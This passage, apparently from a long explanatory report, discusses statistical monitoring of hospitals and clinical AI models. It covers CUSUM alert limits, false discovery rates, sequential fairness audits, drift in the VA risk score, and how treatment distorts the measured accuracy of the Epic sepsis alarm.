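Hospital regulators have the same problem on a larger scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that monitored more than 200,000 indicators for signs of excess deaths. In a smaller example, it compares changes in the rate of a hospital infection at 168 trusts, the organisations that run English public hospitals. Sixteen trusts fell outside the 95% limits, but 8.4 would be expected to by chance alone, so about half of the sixteen may have been false alarms. Statisticians call the expected share of false alarms among all alarms the false discovery rate, and a regulator can set its limits to control that share directly.

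Imperial College has sent English hospitals alerts based on CUSUM charts since 2007, and an early one helped trigger the investigation that exposed severe failings at Stafford Hospital. The system covers 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 trusts, which makes 16,470 charts. A 5% false alarm rate would produce more than 800 false alarms a year. The team set the rate at 0.1% instead, which should produce about 17. In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) estimate that chance could explain 49 of the 255 alerts from 2011 to 2013, or 19%. They add that the true share may be higher, because the calculation assumes all trusts have the same underlying death rate.

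### Did the alerts save lives?

Cecil and colleagues followed 172 of these alerts to see whether deaths fell afterwards. The relative risk of death had risen by about 5% a month in the year before an alert. Over the next nine months it fell by 61%, according to their statistical model. The raw ratio of actual to expected deaths fell by only 40%, from 1.89 in the three months up to the alert to 1.14 about a year later. The model probably gives a larger figure because it compares the later deaths with a continuation of the earlier rise.

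Much of the fall came too early for the alerts to have caused it. The team's letters reached hospitals about three months after a chart crossed its limit, and by then average monthly deaths had already dropped from 3.77 to 2.49. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. But a chart crosses its limit after an unusually bad run, and if bad luck contributed to that run, the next few months will usually look better whatever the hospital does, an effect called regression to the mean. The study also left out repeat alerts, which are more likely to come from hospitals where deaths stayed high. It therefore provides little evidence that the alerts saved lives, although they may have.

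The hospitals' own investigations were slightly more encouraging. In *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) examined 154 alerts that the regulator pursued. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of cases, and in 25% they thought the failings might have affected patients. Half the cases involved errors in how staff had coded the records. But nobody reviewed similar patients at hospitals without an alert, and a careful reader of two dozen sets of notes might find something to improve at almost any hospital.

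### A maternity alarm with a low limit

In late 2025, England began introducing a CUSUM for all its maternity units that counts stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies born at term. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) reports that the chart would have signalled at several units that later had serious incidents, including East Kent and Nottingham. That is a useful test of detection, but a fair assessment also needs the number of signals at units where nothing was wrong.

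The limits are much lower than those for hospital alerts. NHS England's *Annex 4* gives an average run length of 20 for an amber signal and 100 for a red one, and equates these with 95% and 99% confidence that the signal is not due to chance. This is misleading for a chart that runs continuously. If each step is a month, 98 safe units would produce about five false amber signals a month. If two other units really had twice the normal number of deaths and signalled in the same month, only two of the seven signals would be real, which is 29% rather than 95%.

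A low limit may still be sensible here. After a signal, the unit's leaders must complete a safety check within eight working days, which is a much smaller burden than a murder inquiry. NHS England's *Annex 5* compares the system to a smoke alarm. The system does not adjust for mothers' ethnicity or poverty, partly because the data are inadequate and partly because an adjustment could hide real failings. A unit that serves poorer families may therefore signal more often for reasons outside its control. An unadjusted chart is safer for patients only as long as staff take the signals seriously.

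### The same test for an AI model

An outside auditor who wants to know whether a model treats men and women alike can send it cases one at a time and stop once the answer is clear. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, adapt Wald's test for this purpose. They suppose that a regulator tolerates a gap of up to five percentage points between the groups. Many pairs of selection rates have a larger gap and many have a smaller one, so the test compares the best-fitting pair of each kind:

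Λ = log(highest likelihood with a gap above 5 points/highest likelihood with a gap of 5 points or less)

The auditor declares a violation if Λ reaches 2.77, declares the model compliant if Λ falls to −1.56, and otherwise sends another case. If neither happens within 4,000 cases, or before the cases run out, the audit is inconclusive.

Suppose the model approves 40 of the first 100 men and 20 of the first 100 women. The best-fitting rates are 40% and 20%. The best-fitting rates within the tolerance are about 32% and 27%, which make these results about 15 times less likely. Λ is about 2.74, so a 20-point gap after 200 cases is not quite enough to stop the test.

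Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on models they had trained to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They used two datasets, the older Adult data and a 2018 survey of Californians, and ran each audit 20 times. Some audits compared selection rates, and others compared true positive rates, the share of high earners the model correctly identified.

| Audit | True gap | Average cases used | Right answer | Inconclusive |
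|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| Selection rates, Adult | 17.1 points | 215 | 100% | 0% |
| Selection rates, California | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Selection rates, California | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 70% | 30% |
| True positive rates, Adult | 8.2 points | 2,492 | 30% | 70% |
| True positive rates, Adult | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| True positive rates, California | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
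| True positive rates, California | 0.9 points | 1,257 | 90% | 0% |

The number of cases needed depends mainly on how far the true gap is from the tolerance, because the evidence from each case grows roughly with the square of that distance. A gap of 17.2 points is about 2.9 times as far from the tolerance as a gap of 9.2 points, so it should need about an eighth as many cases. It needed about a twelfth, probably because the datasets also differ in other ways.

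An auditor who can see the model's internal scores may need fewer cases. For the California model with the 9.2-point gap, using the scores cut the average number of cases needed from 2,349 to 708. But a difference in average scores is not the same as a difference in decisions, and the scores did not reliably help in auditing true positive rates.

The researchers also compared their method with an ordinary audit that uses every available case up to 4,000. The ordinary audit was right 95% to 100% of the time on the California data, so stopping early used fewer cases but gave up some accuracy. The comparison means little for true positive rates in the Adult data, because the ordinary audit used all 3,362 eligible records, the same ones that defined the true gap, and so was bound to be right every time.

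The 5% limit on false alarms is also less secure here than in Wald's original test. Wald's proof requires the tester to specify the fault in advance, while this method picks the best-fitting gap after seeing the results, which biases it towards finding one. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore treat their limits as working rules and don't claim an exact guarantee. Newer tests based on betting can provide one. In one California audit, the method wrongly failed a compliant model in two of 20 runs, but 20 runs are too few to show whether the real rate is above 5%.

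These experiments produced no other wrong verdicts. Near the tolerance, audits usually ended without a verdict, even when the model breached it by about three points. A regulator that adopts a tolerance therefore also has to decide whether a company may keep using its model after an audit ends without a verdict.

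## The veterans' risk score: drift and delayed outcomes

The auditors of those income models could check each prediction immediately. If a model predicts the next three months, nobody can count its mistakes until three months have passed, and conditions may change in the meantime. The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which provides health care to US military veterans, relies on such a model for more than five million patients. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, tracked its accuracy from 2016 to 2021. The model's predictions were correct for 89.9% of veterans at both the start and end of that period, but the share of its high-risk flags that proved correct fell by more than a fifth.

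### What the score predicts

The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score ranks veterans by their estimated chance of dying or going into hospital within 90 days. The software estimates that chance from age, diagnoses, medicines, test results and recent use of care, then converts each veteran's rank to a score from 0 to 99. VA recalculates the scores every week and uses them to plan care for its sickest patients. Several of its offices treat a score of 90 or more as high risk, for example when tracking how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care.

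Kolla and colleagues applied one version of the formula, which VA had fitted to 2016 records, to every veteran in primary care each December. This produced 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million people. They then checked who had died or entered hospital by the following March. The table is calculated from their published rates and counts a score of 90 or more as a flag.

| Veterans scored in December | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
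|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Died or entered hospital (base rate) | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Flags that proved correct (PPV) | 18.3% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| Cases that the score flagged (true positive rate) | 48% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.9% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% |

Overall accuracy held steady because false flags rose from 82 per 1,000 veterans in the first year to 86 in the last, while missed cases fell from 19 to 15. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that never flagged anyone would have been right about 97% of veterans in 2020. The area under the curve (AUC) also stayed stable. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't.

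Kolla and colleagues estimated that the score falsely flagged 18,288 more people. They also found that predicted risks no longer matched observed ones among the veterans with the highest predicted risk, where the score matters most. They measured all veterans together and did not compare error rates by race or sex, so the drift could have been worse for some groups.

The false flags also distorted VA's own measure of palliative care. The share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit fell from 2.89% in 2018 to 2.76% in 2020 because a smaller share of the group was seriously ill, not because care had worsened. The published figures imply that in both years the visit rate was about 6% among correctly flagged veterans and about 2% among falsely flagged ones.

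### Kinds of drift

Input drift is a change in the mix of cases a model receives. Between 2016 and 2020, 19 of the score's inputs shifted noticeably, including office visits, remote appointments, hospital stays, blood tests and blood pressure. A change in equipment can cause drift even when patients stay the same. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, describe a software update to mammography scanners that altered the images. An unchanged AI model then recalled three times as many women for further tests.

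Base-rate drift is a change in how common the outcome is, such as the fall from 3.9% to 3.1% among veterans scored in December 2019. It matters especially for a score based on rank. VA flags the top tenth however many veterans fall ill, so

PPV = (true positive rate × base rate)/share flagged

If the score had flagged the same share of cases in 2020 as in 2016, the lower base rate alone would have reduced the PPV from 18.3% to about 14.4%, which is nearly the whole fall. The score ranked veterans about as well as before, but the same number of flags included fewer cases because there were fewer cases overall.

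Drift in the relation between inputs and outcomes, often called concept drift, means that the same record now implies a different risk. A new drug might halve hospital admissions for heart failure, for instance, while the model goes on predicting the old rate. Kolla and colleagues did not measure this kind of drift, but their figures suggest that it occurred. The base rate is the average risk across all records:

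P(outcome) = Σ P(inputs) × P(outcome | inputs)

The observed rate of death or hospital admission dropped to 3.1% in 2019, so the inputs or their relation to the outcome must have changed. The score's formula was fixed, so if different inputs explained the drop, the average predicted risk should have fallen too. It stayed at 3.9%. Veterans with similar records were evidently less likely to die or enter hospital than before.

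The researchers name changing inputs as a second cause of the decline in the score's performance, but their test gives this little support. When they refitted the model without the inputs they suspected, its performance drifted just as much.

The study also links the sharpest changes to the Covid-19 pandemic, but the dates make that less certain. The PPV fell most between the veterans scored in December 2018 and those scored in December 2019. The second group's 90 days ended in late March 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted American hospitals for only a few weeks. The study's two shorter comparisons, of 2016 with 2018 and of 2019 with 2020, both leave out the change from 2018 to 2019. Hospitals may have emptied quickly, but other changes, such as in how VA recorded hospital stays, could also have contributed to the drop.

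The remedy depends on the kind of drift. Reducing every predicted risk by a fifth would roughly correct the average, but it would leave the ranking unchanged, so VA would flag the same people and the PPV would stay at 14.3%. To raise the PPV, VA would have to flag fewer people or use a model that ranks people better.

### Measuring input drift

The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of cases in each category before and after a possible change. For every category, the auditor multiplies the change in the share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results:

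PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share)

Suppose the veterans' office visits over 90 days change as follows.

| Office visits | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| One to four | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| More than four | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

Whether an index of 0.063 is large depends on the threshold. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives an index above 0.25 as an example of when to raise an alert. Even a change to 30%, 30% and 40% would not trigger one, because its index is 0.24. Kolla and colleagues used a different measure, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, and counted any value of 0.1 or more as a shift. The rise from 20% to 30% in the table scores about 0.23 on that measure, so it would count as a shift.

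A fixed limit also does not adjust for the number of cases. With k categories and n cases in each period, chance alone produces an average index of about 2(k − 1)/n. For ten categories and 100 cases, that is 0.18, which is most of the way to the alert limit. With as many cases as VA has, it is practically zero.

### When inputs and accuracy part ways

An input can shift without affecting the predictions much if the model gives it little weight. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services uses to choose which chronic patients nurses should follow up with. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one blood test's results. Clalit reran the model with and without corrected values and concluded that the same shift in a more influential input could have affected the final score.

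A model may also work equally well for the new mix of patients. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a tool that predicts whether a blood culture will be positive. In the year to September 2022, the hospital changed its Covid-19 rules and treatments almost monthly, and used the tool on 328 patients with a disease absent from its training data. The tool's AUC was 0.78, close to earlier results, and control charts showed no loss of performance.

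A model can become less accurate while its inputs look stable if the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. In the heart failure example, the share of patients with the condition might stay at exactly 5% while their risk of admission drops from 20% to 10%. The index for that input would be zero, even though the model would now predict twice the true risk for those patients.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested how well a model's accuracy reveals a change in its inputs. They used 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020, and a model that looks for 14 conditions. A second program reduced each image to 512 numbers, which the researchers used with the model's outputs to test whether recent X-rays differed from earlier ones. The test detected the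 arrival of Covid-19, with some delay, while the model's average AUC, a measure of accuracy, barely moved. The researchers took the correct answers from software that read radiologists' reports, so an error in that software could have hidden a real loss of accuracy.

They also created artificial shifts by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images. The test detected the shift when 5% were replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. One likely reason is that 62% of patients were already over 65, so replacing 30% raised their share by only about 11 points. When images from men were added instead, the test detected the shift once they replaced 40% of the 4,000-image sample, but never detected it in a sample of 500.

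Calibration may reveal trouble sooner than AUC. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unaltered AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. One predicted which inpatients would need intensive care. In its first six months of use, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and its calibration slope from 1.01 to 0.88. A slope below 1 means the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low. Later the AUC fell to 0.78 and the slope to 0.71. Across the four systems, loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing or late data than with patients' demographics. A hospital can count missing data immediately, but four systems are too few to show that it is a reliable warning in general.

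### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and their outcomes become known after 90 days. It will have made 90,000 decisions before anyone can check the first day's results. The auditor then has to wait for enough outcomes to tell a fault from bad luck. If L is the delay before each outcome, n the number of flagged cases needed, r the number of decisions a day and f the share flagged, the total wait is

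L + n/(rf)

The table assumes that the system flags 10% of cases and that 18.3% of flags are normally correct. The auditor tests once, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fault.

| PPV after the fault | Flagged cases needed | Days to collect them | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | About 690 | 7 | 97 days |
| 16.3% | About 2,850 | 29 | 119 days |
| 17.3% | About 11,600 | 116 | 206 days |

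The auditor would be unlikely to notice a fall as large as VA's until the system had made about 97,000 decisions, or a fall of one point until it had made about 206,000. After a repair, the auditor would wait at least another 90 days to learn whether it had worked. VA scores so many people that its wait would be close to the 90-day minimum, if someone was checking. Kolla and colleagues published their findings in August 2025, more than four years after the last outcomes in their data.

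### Faster stand-ins

The auditor can shorten the wait by using an earlier outcome, such as death or hospital admission within 30 days instead of 90. Suppose 6% of flagged patients normally have the outcome within 30 days, about a third of the 90-day total. Because the outcome is rarer, the auditor needs about 2,400 flagged cases to detect the same proportional fall as in the table's first row. Collecting them takes 24 days, so with the 30-day follow-up the total wait drops from 97 days to 54.

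The link between the early outcome and the later one may itself drift. If hospitals postpone admissions by a few weeks, only 3% of flagged patients might enter hospital within 30 days, while 18% still do within 90. The auditor would wrongly conclude that half the good flags had disappeared. It is worse when the early outcome stays steady and hides a growing problem. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that such substitute labels can be noisy and become less reliable over time. An auditor who uses them should keep checking a sample against the full outcome when it arrives.

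Another stand-in requires no outcomes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tracks how often an AI model reports each finding on medical scans and compares that with the rate expected for patients of the same age and sex. Its charts are designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a finding. They can signal a change within days, but a pneumonia outbreak would produce the same signal as a model that has started to over-report pneumonia.

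### CUSUM charts for medical-imaging AI

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, applied the CUSUM chart used to monitor doctors and hospitals to an AI model that looks for breast cancer. They tracked the share of scans the model called negative, which is known at once. When a sudden drift moved the monitored measure by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart signalled after five days on average. False alarms were about 293 days apart. At 40 scans a day, the researchers expected almost no false alarms over 60 days.

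Their earlier paper, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (2024), shows how such a test works. The team ran a model on mammograms from 12,800 patients without cancer, at 100 exams a day for 60 simulated days. For the next 60 days, they filtered the images to remove visual noise. The share of exams the model correctly cleared rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, or about 1.6 standard deviations. They repeated this 1,000 times with different settings. In the table, the allowance is the daily deviation that the chart does not count, and both settings are in standard deviations.

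| Allowance | Limit | Average days to detect the change | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 7.1 | 14,979 |

The last false alarm figure is based on only about four alarms in 60,000 simulated days, so it is very uncertain. The change in this experiment was an improvement, at least for patients without cancer. This kind of chart detects changes in either direction, so someone still has to find out whether a change is harmful. The dataset contained too few cancers for the team to track how many the model missed, and missing a cancer is the more serious error.

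A change of 1.5 standard deviations can be medically large or small, depending on how many scans a hospital performs. With 25 exams a day instead of 100, the daily figures would vary twice as much, and the same filter would shift them by only about 0.8 standard deviations. In a separate simulation by the team, a change of 0.6 standard deviations took about 27 days to detect.

Charts can catch some input faults quickly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) simulated a hospital that sends 100 images a day to a chest X-ray model. When the share of images of the wrong type rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%, their system detected the change within two days.

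*KAISEN* (2026) tested a monitor on clinical risk models in 48 runs, each with an artificial shift. At its middle setting, the monitor detected 40 of the 48 shifts, after an average of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. The strictest setting raised less than a fifth as many false alarms as the loosest, but detection took an average of about 3,400 patients instead of 1,800. These averages exclude the shifts the monitor missed.

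### The case for routine monitoring

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals usually check deployed models by hand, irregularly and with average measures that can hide a failure in one group of patients. They want statistically valid monitoring, meaning tests that state in advance how often they will raise a false alarm and how often they will miss a real fault. An auditor would first test whether the data had changed, then whether performance had fallen by more than an agreed amount τ:

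performance before − performance now > τ

If it had, the auditor would look for the patients most affected. Dolin and colleagues also consider models that keep learning from new data. Such a model can adapt immediately, but it needs a steady supply of outcomes, and auditors struggle to trace its faults because it keeps changing.

Their first test, which checks for changed data, also needs a tolerance in an organisation as large as VA. With 5.5 million records a year, a change from 50.0% to 50.1% in one input would be statistically significant but would hardly affect anyone. Without a tolerance, the test will trigger constant investigations of harmless shifts.

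Estimates of how many organisations monitor their models depend on what counts as monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, included a plan to monitor them after launch. That figure counts plans in approval documents, so some of the other companies may monitor their products without saying so there.

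Hospitals report much more monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 79% of American hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, and 58% said they did so for all or most. Another 18% did not know. A single check soon after launch could count as a yes, and only about half of the invited hospitals responded.

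The FDA also collects reports of individual incidents with medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports about AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that many were incomplete or misleading. The reports also left out the most important risks, such as training data that did not represent the patients. A doctor can report a broken scanner, but would have no single incident to report if a slightly larger share of flags were wrong.

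There is also little evidence on what monitoring achieves. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic papers and industry documents, found that most sources on monitoring generative AI claimed real-world use but did not evaluate it. Across the field, it found much more evidence on how well monitors detect technical problems than on how they affect the people and organisations that use them.

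## A hospital sepsis alarm: when the prediction changes the outcome

VA had to wait 90 days to learn whether its predictions were right. A sepsis alarm predicts only the next few hours, but it can be harder to check because doctors try to prevent what it predicts. In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that warns staff about patients at risk.

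If staff respond to an alert with antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows an alert without sepsis, just as it would for a false alert. Researchers use the term performativity for predictions that change the outcomes they predict.

### The test at Michigan Medicine

The Epic Sepsis Model comes with Epic Systems' medical records software, which is used for more than half of American patients. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's health system published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of them.

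The model's AUC was 0.63, so it ranked a random hospitalisation with sepsis above a random one without it 63% of the time. A coin toss would score 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. When the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that staff would have had to check 109 patients per case if they rechecked at every high score for sepsis in the next four hours.

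Doctors had already recognised many of the cases. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, 60% received timely antibiotics. The model flagged 183 patients who did not receive timely antibiotics. These figures imply that about 870 patients with sepsis went without timely antibiotics, and that the model flagged about a fifth of them.

### Epic's reply and its newer model

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration, with a low threshold that suits a rapid response team but not ordinary doctors and nurses. It also argued that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The threshold also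 can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen.

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a doctor intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to the federal government's and discarded scores produced after a doctor had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones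 before treatment began.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports an average of 0.65 across published tests. Epic replied that most of those tests covered its first-generation models.

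Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 for scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, so the new version does more than detect doctors' existing suspicions.

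Most of the new model's alerts are still false. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score that caught this share of cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new model and more than 100 were still using the old one.

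### Alert volume during the first wave of Covid-19

A hospital can count alerts every day without knowing who has sepsis. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of the model around the start of the pandemic. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first Covid-19 case.

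| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In a hospital with 400 patients, chance would typically move a 9% alert rate by about 1.5 percentage points if patients were independent, so a rate of 21% would stand out on the first day. Because hospitals were emptying, the share of patients with an alert began to rise a week before the number of alerts did. An auditor looking for a change in the patients should therefore track the share, while the number of alerts is a better measure of the burden on staff.

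Neither figure shows whether the alerts are wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the increase could have occurred because the remaining patients were sicker, or because the model was flagging Covid-19 as sepsis.

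Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients goes from 90 alerts a day to 210, and 11 of the original 90 were correct. If 25 of the 210 are correct, precision is still 12% and the model is finding more sick people. If only 11 are correct, precision has fallen to 5%. The alert count is the same in both cases. It can also stay level while the model gets worse, if fewer of the alerts are correct.

Nurses at Michigan Medicine noticed the increase. According to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, they reported a number of alerts that "felt untenable", and the hospital paused the alarm in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the pause may have silenced some useful warnings. But staff can respond to only so many alerts, and the hospitals' sepsis procedures assumed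 a bacterial infection, so even correct alerts might have prompted the wrong treatment.

### How acting on alerts changes the record

An auditor checks alerts against patient outcomes, but a successful alarm changes those outcomes. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would develop sepsis without extra treatment. If doctors act on the alerts and prevent half of these cases, only 100 appear in the record. The model's recorded positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that proved correct, falls from 20% to 10%, although the model has not changed.

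An alarm can also make its own predictions look more accurate. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 requires organ damage and a suspected infection, and an infection counts as suspected only if a doctor orders both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. Suppose 100 of the flagged patients have organ damage from a cause other than infection. If the alert prompts doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for them, they will count as sepsis cases in the record.

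| | No effect on care | Treatment prevents 100 cases | Testing adds 100 recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis among 1,000 patients with an alert | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Recorded PPV | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded sepsis among 9,000 patients without an alert | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of recorded cases that the model flagged | 67% | 50% | 75% |

If both effects happened at once, they would cancel out and the recorded PPV would stay at 20%. A stable PPV therefore doesn't prove that the alarm has no effect on care.

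In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show how severe the first distortion can become. They altered the records behind a published hospital model to simulate doctors treating more of the flagged patients and preventing more of their bad outcomes. In the most extreme case, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer bad outcomes, in this case because treatment had worked. A hospital that relied on this AUC might switch off an excellent model, or retrain it on records that make the sickest patients look safe.

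Epic (2021) publicised an independent study in which its sepsis alarm led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that a prediction can also fulfil itself. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, and the patient then dies, the prediction will count as correct.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the new Epic model's measured accuracy. They consider a large effect unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when hospitals switched models. This is only partly reassuring, since the hospitals had been using the old model's alerts before the switch. The comparison may also favour the new model, because its alerts could prompt the orders that define a sepsis case, while the old model ran without sending alerts.

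### Comparing untreated patients with the same score

An auditor can avoid the effect of treatment by looking only at untreated patients, but that group changes whenever doctors start to trust the model more, because they tend to treat patients with high scores. In the example below, 1,000 patients have a 5% risk of sepsis and another 1,000 have a 40% risk. The model predicts both risks correctly, and doctors treat only the second group.

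| Share of the high-risk group treated | Sepsis among untreated low-risk patients | Sepsis among untreated high-risk patients | Sepsis among all untreated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 370 of 1,800 (21%) |
| 80% | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 130 of 1,200 (11%) |

The overall rate halves, but the rate at each level of predicted risk stays the same. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes monitoring conditional performance, which is how often untreated patients with a given score have the outcome.

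They prove that this works under either of two assumptions. One is that, among patients with the same score, outcomes are missing at random, as in the bail example. The auditor can relax this assumption by comparing patients who have the same recorded symptoms as well as the same score.

Under the other assumption, doctors can know things that aren't in the records, as long as the effect of that knowledge stays constant. Suppose patients with a certain score have a 40% risk, but doctors pick out the sickest for treatment, so only 30% of the untreated develop sepsis. If the true risk rises to 50% and the untreated rate rises to 40%, an auditor relying on the untreated rate underestimates the risk both times but still measures the ten-point rise correctly. That is enough for a chart used only to detect changes. The auditor cannot verify either assumption from the records.

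The chart itself is a CUSUM. In its simplest form, with Yᵢ equal to 1 if untreated patient i has the outcome and pᵢ the risk that patients with that score had before monitoring began, it plots

C(t) = max over s ≤ t of |(Yₛ − pₛ) + … + (Yₜ − pₜ)|

For every possible starting date of the fault, the chart calculates the total excess or shortfall, and it keeps the largest. Doctors' habits change which patients remain untreated, which changes the amount of random variation, so a fixed limit would be too strict at some times and too loose at others. Feng and colleagues therefore recalculate the limit as patients arrive. They repeatedly simulate outcomes for the same patients as if nothing were wrong, then set the limit so that only an agreed share of the simulated charts has crossed it by the current date.

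In simulations with a 10% limit on false alarms, the method usually detected a fault sooner than the alternatives. But when the fault affected the patients with the highest predicted risk, detection took longer the more doctors trusted the model, because few of those patients went untreated. A rival method, which gives extra weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat, never detected the fault at the highest level of trust. When the fault also affected low-risk patients, trust made little difference, because many low-risk patients remained untreated.

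The method also depends on doctors not changing their hidden criteria just as the model develops a fault. In one simulation, they began to rely more on information the model lacked at that point, and the chance of detecting the fault fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because doctors would have to know exactly when the model had failed.

### The nausea model

Feng and colleagues also tried the chart on real records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict postoperative nausea and vomiting, which doctors can prevent with drugs. They used 200 patients to establish the normal pattern, started monitoring with patients from December 2019, and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

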